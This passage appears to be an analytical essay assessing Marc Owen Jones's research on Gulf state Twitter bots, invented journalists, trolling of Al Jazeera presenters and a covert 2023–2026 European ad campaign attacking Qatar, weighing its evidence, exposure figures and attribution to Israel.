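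Other methods look for common signs of a bot, such as a stock photograph, constant retweeting or very frequent posts. Abrahams and Leber (2021), in *Electronic Armies or Cyber Knights?*, point out that these signs could equally fit a frightened citizen in an autocracy who has nowhere else to talk politics. They prefer Jones's approach because it looks for groups of accounts that are too similar to be a coincidence. Some of Jones's follow-up checks, especially the one for generic profiles, rely on the signs they distrust, but those signs are stronger evidence when hundreds of accounts created on the same day share them.

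One of their own examples shows the method at its best, because the pattern is hard to explain innocently. Among the accounts using a hashtag about arrested Saudi women's rights activists, 133 had joined Twitter on the same day in May 2018. Of these, 127 posted from Twitter's website, the source of only 6.4 per cent of all tweets on the hashtag, and did nothing but retweet two messages from one user.

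### How much of the conversation was fake?

Alexei Abrahams, who had worked with Jones on bots, later applied the birthday method with Andrew Leber to 279 political hashtags from October 2019 to January 2020. They flagged accounts created on any day when the number of new accounts was more than two standard deviations above the previous month's average. On average, this caught only 6.1 per cent of the users on a hashtag. As a second test, they counted accounts that had since disappeared or that Twitter had suspended, which made up 8.8 per cent. Both shares were higher on small hashtags.

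They call these figures overestimates, since real people also join on busy days. That is fair for new accounts, but it overlooks bots with older ones. The second test depends on Twitter's ability to spot bots, and Twitter had left the Saudi 24 network running for years. The study also covers a different period from Jones's, by which time Twitter had removed thousands of Gulf accounts. So it doesn't overturn Jones's figures for 2017, but it shows that they shouldn't be applied to Middle Eastern Twitter as a whole.

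Some of Jones's later statements go beyond the data. In 2025 Jones claimed that most tweets about Qatar came from bots or trolls, citing the 2019 paper, which doesn't show this. In its two samples for the word "Qatar", bots wrote about 17 per cent of the tweets in May 2017 and 18 per cent the following January. *A plague of Twitter bots is roiling the Middle East* (Jones and Abrahams, 2018) also gives 17 per cent for 2017, rising to 29 per cent by May 2018. For bots and trolls together to account for most tweets, human trolls would have had to write between a fifth and a third of the total, and the 2019 paper doesn't count trolls.

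The same 2018 article says outright that Gulf regimes create thousands of bots or order their creation, whereas the paper says it is difficult to determine who was behind them. *Saudi, UAE Twitter takedowns won’t curb rampant disinformation on Arab Twitter* (Jones, 2019) puts the number of bots used against Qatar at "hundreds of thousands". The nine samples contain roughly 30,000 at most, though they cover only a few of the affected hashtags.

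Abrahams and Leber mainly dispute how much bots matter. They think influential people, whom they call "cyber knights", drive much of the online support for Gulf governments, either from conviction or because the authorities have bribed or frightened them. On a hashtag that branded the women's rights activists as agents of foreign embassies, 6 per cent of tweets came from accounts that Twitter later suspended. The figure was 17 per cent for a conservative protest against a Russian circus in Riyadh, a protest the Saudi government had no obvious reason to promote.

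In February 2021, after American intelligence blamed the Saudi crown prince for Khashoggi's murder, Jones and others quickly found thousands of bots defending the prince. But Leber and Abrahams (2021), studying the same campaign in *Saudi Twitter blew up with support for the crown prince*, found that the roughly 8,600 coordinated accounts on the largest hashtag made up no more than 4 per cent of participants. Just over 1 per cent of users received 80 per cent of the retweets. Thousands of bots can make a hashtag trend and still have little effect on what most people read on it. Jones has since moved closer to this view, citing Abrahams and Leber in 2025 to support the point that elites drive online conversation in the Gulf.

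### Invented journalists and real trolls

In 2020 Jones helped to uncover that nearly fifty news outlets had published more than a hundred opinion articles on Middle Eastern politics under the names of journalists who did not exist. Whoever invented them had used stolen Facebook photographs and AI-generated faces. The editors never interviewed the supposed journalists on video, though doing so would probably have ended the scheme at once.

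The Daily Beast broke the story in July 2020 under reporter Adam Rawnsley's byline. Jones describes the investigation as joint work with Rawnsley but doesn't say who found which fake, so neither can be credited with the whole discovery. They did not identify the sponsor, though Jones thinks a public relations firm working for a government was most likely responsible. That is a reasonable guess, since the articles took a lot of work and could have earned little, but the false photographs don't show who paid for them.

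The same summer, thousands of well-known and verified Saudi accounts attacked two Al Jazeera presenters, Ghada Oueiss and Ola Fares. Jones counted more than 25,000 tweets, retweets and replies aimed at them in 24 hours, according to Middle East Eye's *Saudi smear campaign targets Al Jazeera journalists*. Jones wrote again about the attempted silencing of an Al Jazeera journalist in a 2021 article on "state-aligned misogynistic disinformation", listed among the publications at Northwestern University in Qatar. The article argues that speed and volume are part of the harm, just as a beating is worse than a single punch.

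"State-aligned" is a careful term because it describes whose interests the attackers served without claiming that a government gave the orders. The case also fits Abrahams and Leber's argument fairly well, since the attackers were prominent people with real followings, and removing every bot from Twitter would have left most of them in place.

### The 2022 book

*Digital Authoritarianism in the Middle East* brings these cases together. Jones argues that Gulf governments, especially those of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, use online deception to control their own citizens and influence other countries. He also argues that Western companies help them, with public relations firms whitewashing human rights abuses and social media companies tolerating the manipulation. The chapters listed by its publisher, Hurst, also cover fake football fans, Covid-19, and interference in elections and protests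 from Iraq to Algeria.

Part of the case against Twitter is that its chief executive met the Saudi crown prince even after the company learned that Saudi spies had worked inside it. In September 2019 Twitter removed about 4,525 accounts linked to Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, which Jones dismissed as a token gesture. Western firms' role in any particular campaign is harder to show than their involvement in general, because contracts are secret. Jones's favourite comparison is with South Africa, where the British firm Bell Pottinger used fake accounts to stir up racial tension for a wealthy client.

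The reviewers Hurst quotes liked the book. *Bustan* called it a "much-needed addition" to the field, and *Asian Affairs* recommended it as a warning to readers unfamiliar with such manipulation. The reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* thought it would persuade readers that they can no longer tell whether anything online is true, though Jones's own research depends on being able to tell.

The most substantial challenge to the book's picture of the Gulf is still Abrahams and Leber's paper of the year before, though Abrahams endorsed the book and called Jones's knowledge of media manipulation in the region "unrivalled". Jones's evidence that Gulf governments and their supporters deceive people online is compatible with the view that bots are a minor part of how they do it. *A Storm of Tweets* (Leber and Abrahams, 2019) had already presented evidence that governments used Twitter for propaganda during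 the Gulf crisis.

### What researchers can still see

Twitter has changed since all these figures were collected. In 2023 the company, now called X, ended the free data access Jones had relied on, and it now charges for access. Profiles still show the month an account joined, but copying that by hand for 30,000 accounts is impractical, and the month alone can't reveal a batch of accounts created on a single day. Verification is also less useful, since anyone with a credit card can buy it.

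Twitter published lists of accounts it linked to governments only briefly. The company chose which accounts to include, and Jones notes that the lists left out accounts run by the American military. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes reports on the fake networks it removes, but these are mostly summaries. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for following public posts, and it now offers approved researchers its Content Library instead.

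Since October 2025 researchers have also been able to apply for the largest platforms' internal data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but only to study risks to the EU. It would be hard for them to get data for a study of Saudi accounts addressing other Saudis, like much of Jones's early work, but easier for one of a covert campaign aimed at Europeans.

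## Covert advertising, generative AI and the question of independence

Jones's largest investigation so far depends much less on Twitter data. From October 2023 to October 2026, someone paid for advertisements in 30 countries, mostly in Europe, that attacked Muslims, migrants, Qatar and Iran. Jones and Sohan Dsouza, an independent researcher, collected the ads for three years. Ads are in one way easier to study than ordinary posts, because the big platforms keep public archives of some of them.

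The two published their first findings in July 2024 as *The Qatar Plot*. By then they had found at least 978 ads on 25 Facebook pages. Their 2026 report, *Manufacturing the Great Replacement*, raises the Facebook count to 1,473 and adds YouTube and TikTok.

### From hostages to the "Great Replacement"

In October 2023, the month Hamas attacked Israel, billboards went up around Lebanon with the slogan "Lebanon does not want war". Many named One Peace Global as their sponsor, but according to Jones and Dsouza, no such organisation existed. Social media accounts with names such as "Shia Against the War" blamed the fighting on Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah, and left out Israel.

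In Europe, the advertisers first attacked the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. They then appealed to Sheikha Moza, the mother of Qatar's emir, to help free the Israeli hostages in Gaza. Qatar was mediating between Israel and Hamas at the time. Soon the advertisers were urging boycotts of Qatar Airways, Harrods and the football club Paris Saint-Germain, all owned by Qatar.

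Later ads drew on the Great Replacement, a racist conspiracy theory that a hidden elite is replacing Europe's white population with immigrants, especially Muslims. The advertisers cast Qatar as the organiser, a role that antisemitic versions of the theory often give to the financier George Soros.

In France, the advertisers used a Facebook page called Défendons la laïcité ("Let's defend secularism"), which started with slogans about leaving religion at home and later blamed Qatari money for Islamic immigration, according to a Bluesky thread by Jones (2026). It ran 200 ads in 184 days. In Britain, days before the emir's state visit in 2024, the advertisers used a picture of the Princess of Wales and told her that meeting him was "like meeting Bin Laden", Jones (2026) wrote in *Revealed* for the news site The Nerve. By 24 February 2026, four days before American and Israeli strikes on Iran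 began, TikTok users in Europe were seeing ads for regime change in Tehran.

The buyers used 72 campaign names and 64 Facebook page identities, which made one operation look like dozens of small protest groups. They also bought ads through other people's accounts. In another thread, Jones (2026) traced purchases to Vietnam, Brazil and Belgium. A man in Vietnam said he had sold his services to someone on Telegram. A Brazilian agency said it had sold its Google advertising accounts to a Facebook user who had since deleted their profile. The French activist site Contre Attaque reported that misspellings such as "Q4TAR" helped the ads get past automated moderation (*Israël mène une vaste campagne de propagande raciste en Europe*, 2026).

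Meta said it had removed the network around mid-May 2024. Yet Jones found that ads from Défendons la laïcité reached 3.7 million people on 13 June, so the removal was either incomplete or later than Meta said. The advertisers returned under new names that November and were buying ads on a large scale again by October 2025.

### What the 533 million counts

The total of 533 million exposures is a composite, as Jones and Dsouza say themselves. It draws on these figures:

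| Material | Recorded figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pages covered by the tracker AdClarity | 262 million | Impressions |
| 1,473 Facebook ads | 94.7 million | Reach |
| 189 YouTube videos | 132 million | Views |
| 359 TikTok ads | 72.2 million | Reach |
| 105 videos on one TikTok account | 5.6 million | Views |

An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so a person who sees the same ad ten times accounts for ten impressions. Reach is a platform's estimate of how many different people saw an ad. Adding up the reach of many ads counts the same person once for each ad they saw. Platforms count a view when someone plays a video for a minimum time, which varies from one platform to another.

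The figures in the table add up to 566.5 million, 33.5 million more than the published total. Jones and Dsouza probably left out some Facebook reach to avoid double-counting pages that AdClarity had also covered.

Jones reports 154 million exposures to the ads in Britain, a country of about 70 million people, so the number of exposures is far higher than the number of people reached. Many Britons must have seen the ads several times, and many others may never have seen one.

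The mixture of units also affects the claim that this was one of the largest influence campaigns on record. Jones compares the 533 million with 288 million impressions for Russia's activity on Twitter in 2016, while noting that platforms count audiences differently. The campaign's recorded impressions alone total 262 million, slightly below Russia's figure, but that comparison understates the campaign because it leaves out YouTube and TikTok. The campaign was clearly very large, but its rank depends on the unit used.

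The ad tracker AdClarity recorded $1.59 million in spending on the 17 pages it covered. Meta, which sold the Facebook ads, disclosed $1.2 million up to July 2024. The two figures may not cover the same pages or months, but they are close enough to make AdClarity's figure believable. Jones and Dsouza put the cost of the whole operation at between $5 million and $11 million, according to YAC News' *Covert campaign traced to Israel pushed the far right's "Great Replacement" myth* (2026).

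They also project 831 million exposures once they allow for ads missing from the archives. Contre Attaque reported this estimate as more than 830 million actual views.

### Generative AI and "authenticity vacuums"

The people behind the campaign used AI to make images, songs and videos. In 2026 these included clips sarcastically thanking Iran "for destroying the South" of Lebanon. Two years earlier, Meta failed to flag any of the AI images described in *The Qatar Plot*, despite its policy of flagging such images. AI probably made it cheaper to keep creating new campaigns, but the advertisers still had to pay to show them to people.

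Jones's broader worry about AI concerns research. In the 2025 essay on thirteen years of online work, Jones argues that governments and private companies have used bots, invented people and coordinated disinformation to create "authenticity vacuums" online. In these spaces, scholars can no longer assume that an account belongs to the person it appears to, or to any real person. Many scholars had moved their research online because visiting the Middle East was dangerous, and some had found that anonymity made people more open. But anonymity also lets one operator pose as hundreds of people. Jones wants scholars to rethink their methods and ethics, and considers the assumptions behind digital data especially important now that generative AI has arrived.

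Jones's first clue to the sectarian accounts in 2016 was that 219 tweets contained the same sentence. A language model can now write 219 different sentences with the same meaning for almost nothing. Creation dates would still expose accounts set up in bulk, but the follow-up checks on wording and profiles would be much less useful.

Influence operators have started using language models this way. In October 2023, Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs allocated $2 million to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, to create hundreds of fake American accounts aimed at members of Congress, according to the newsletter Insight to Incite. ChatGPT wrote the posts, as OpenAI later confirmed. STOIC's exposure shows that AI-written accounts can be caught, but not how many others escape detection.

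### Who was behind the ads?

Jones and Dsouza distinguish between the people who ran the campaign and the client who paid for it. *The tip of the iceberg*, a sympathetic commentary by Nangle and Epstein (2026), reports that they attribute the campaign with "moderate to high confidence" to operators based in Israel. On their website, however, Jones and Dsouza write that the ultimate client's identity "remains unknown".

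The evidence about the operators varies in strength. Files from the campaign's own channels showed a Sunday-to-Thursday working week and a daytime schedule that fitted Israeli summer time. This pattern alone proves little, because Saudi Arabia has the same working week and, in summer, the same clock time as Israel. The files also had Hebrew drive and folder names, which are much harder to explain without Hebrew-speaking staff. A forger could have planted these names, but would have had to anticipate that someone would eventually examine the files.

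Another clue comes from Wikipedia, where a network of sockpuppet accounts edited articles about Qatar's influence. One of the editors apparently revealed an Israeli IP address by mistake, which is better evidence than a location someone chose to display. But it is evidence about the ads only if the same people ran both the ads and the accounts, and Jones says only that the campaign "appeared" to use the network.

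Together these clues make it likely that the operators were Israeli, but they don't show whether the operators worked for Israel's government, a private donor or a foreign customer. Qatar's Gulf rivals, for instance, had their own reasons to pay for attacks on it.

The best argument that the client was Israeli is how closely the ads followed Israeli concerns. They began with the hostages and attacked Iran as well as Qatar. According to Contre Attaque, ads promoting the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán appeared in November 2024 on the day the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, just before Orbán invited Netanyahu to Hungary. Johnnie Moore, an American public relations executive who later chaired the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, promoted campaign material in 2024, though that doesn't establish who made it. The STOIC contract shows that, in the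 month these ads began, an Israeli ministry was willing to pay a private firm for covert work abroad.

*Israeli ‘influence campaign against Qatar’ launched after October 7 attack* (2026), an Al Jazeera article carried by the Dominican Republic Post, cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about a secret Israeli campaign to make Qatar push Hamas into releasing the hostages. About 30 people, including political advisers and specialists in psychological warfare, started it days after the Hamas attack. Its aim matches that of the early ads, but Haaretz called it "civilian", and its members raised donations. It also stopped abruptly, whereas the ads continued for three years. Even if the two were connected, the client could have been private.

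Jones has sometimes gone further in public. Two days after the report came out, he began a thread with "How Israel-backed entities interfered in European elections". Most readers would take "Israel-backed" to mean that Israel paid or otherwise supported the operators, though it could loosely describe a campaign run from Israel in support of Israeli aims. Jones and Dsouza had not established that Israel supported the operators. The headline of Jones's article for The Nerve, "the trail that leads to Israel", fits the evidence better, as does Le Monde's reference to "possible" interference. Contre Attaque directly accused the Israeli state.

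Payment records could show who was responsible for the ads. Meta, Google and TikTok know which cards and companies paid for them, and a court or regulator could trace the payments back through the intermediaries. Meta said in 2024 that it did not know who was responsible, so its records may identify only the people who resold the accounts.

### Did the ads change anything?

Jones argues that the campaign was meant to shift attitudes over several years and that it intensified just before elections. The evidence on timing is mixed. If the advertisers did time their spending to elections, that would be evidence of their aims but not of the campaign's effect.

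Germany is the strongest case. About 26.6 million of its 40.2 million exposures in 2026, or two thirds, came in about a quarter of the period, between late June and the Saxony-Anhalt state election on 6 September. However, the most-viewed video from those weeks was about Berlin, a different state, and belonged to a series advertising an imaginary "Euro Summer Fest". Advertisers would have had reason to run that series in summer even without an election.

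The French figures are less convincing. Jones counts 37 million exposures between July and the Senate election of 27 September 2026, but an electoral college made up mostly of local councillors, not the public, elects French senators. The monthly rate also rose after the vote, with another 18 million exposures in October. The advertisers may have been looking ahead to the 2027 presidential election. In Italy, the last dated ad ran four weeks before the first round of the municipal elections, and most of the TikTok ads there were about Iran.

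The same caution applies to Britain. In The Nerve, Jones points out that the ads ran in the months before the 2024 general election and the anti-Muslim riots that followed the Southport murders. But according to his thread, the buying stopped on 17 May 2024, five days before the prime minister called the election and more than two months before the riots began at the end of July. The ads could still have had an effect, since an election was already widely expected that year and prejudice can persist after an ad stops running. But the timing makes it harder to claim that the advertisers were responding to events.

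An exposure also does not show what the viewer thought. A student who saw a campaign ad on a revision website in October 2025 posted a photograph of it on Reddit, complaining that the ads were "getting out of hand". The student's view of the ad counts towards an exposure total in the same way as a view by someone who agreed with it. A petition in the name of an invented human rights group collected more than 7,500 signatures. If genuine, they are at least evidence that some people acted, though the number is tiny next to 533 million.

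Researchers at Clemson University in the United States have found a better way to measure one effect of disinformation, how much of the online conversation a false story takes up. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill. The researchers studied 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian operation called Storm-1516. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could count how often it appeared in X posts about him before and after the story came out. On average, a planted story made up about 8 per cent of the conversation about him in the following week.

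Linvill thinks the Russians mainly wanted to change what people talked about, which can influence politicians who mistake online talk for public opinion. This supports Jones's view that a campaign can matter without changing anyone's mind, but it doesn't show that the campaign against Qatar had a similar effect, because people can see an ad without repeating its message.

Someone could adapt the Clemson method, though. The idea that Qatar is directing Muslim migration is unusual enough to search for, and the ads reached some countries much earlier and more heavily than others. If ordinary users began repeating the idea soon after the ads arrived, and mostly in the countries that received them, Jones and Dsouza would have good evidence of influence. The Great Replacement theory itself would be a poor test, since it was already popular on the far right.

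### Working on Qatar's enemies from Qatar

Qatar pays for both universities where Jones has worked in Doha. The state-backed Qatar Foundation set up Hamad bin Khalifa University and covers the costs of Northwestern's campus in the city. Jones has spent three years investigating attacks on Sheikha Moza, who co-founded the foundation and has long chaired it.

The most serious worry this raises is that Jones could report every fact accurately and still avoid Qatar as a subject. The 2025 essay gives good reason for this worry. In it, Jones describes how universities' concern for their reputations encourages staff to censor themselves, and recalls a British university deleting one of Jones's tweets because it drew attention to accusations of Islamophobia there. A university that depends on the Qatari state has at least as much reason to avoid embarrassing its patron.

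Jones would have plenty to study in Qatar itself. According to *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026), an Israeli report by the watchdog FakeReporter and the Brandeis Institute lists Qatar, Iran and Russia among the countries using fake profiles to spread divisive messages to Israelis before an election. How Jones handles networks like these is a better test of his independence than another exposé of Qatar's opponents.

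Jones mostly treats the charge of working for Qatar as part of a long history of abuse. According to the essay, the same attackers have called Jones "a Qatari and Iranian stooge", a Shia, an atheist and a Western secret agent. That is a fair answer to the trolls, whose accusations contradict one another, but it doesn't address the question of funding.

A better defence is that Jones began working on anti-Qatar bots before moving to Doha. The 2019 paper, which leans towards hashtags attacking Qatar, also came from research at Exeter. A Qatari salary cannot explain either, though it could have encouraged Jones to stay with the subject.

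Jones's opinions about Israel may matter more than the salary. The essay refers to Israel's "illegal occupation of Gaza" and describes how a Daily Telegraph journalist searched the tweets of Jones and other board members of a Bahraini rights group for anything that could look antisemitic. Jones rejects the accusation and considers the search an attempt to smear critics of Israel. Someone with such firm views could be too quick to attribute an anonymous campaign to Israel's government, and the phrase "Israel-backed entities" is the clearest sign of that.

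The central findings about the ads, however, don't depend on trusting Jones. Dsouza does not work for a Qatari university. Meta removed the first network and disclosed what it had earned from it. Anuj Chopra, a journalist at the news agency AFP, contacted key figures in the campaign and published a separate account. Jones and Dsouza have also published a list of every page, channel and advertiser they identified, which anyone can compare with the platforms' archives. The attribution to Israel has had less outside checking, so it needs the most scrutiny.
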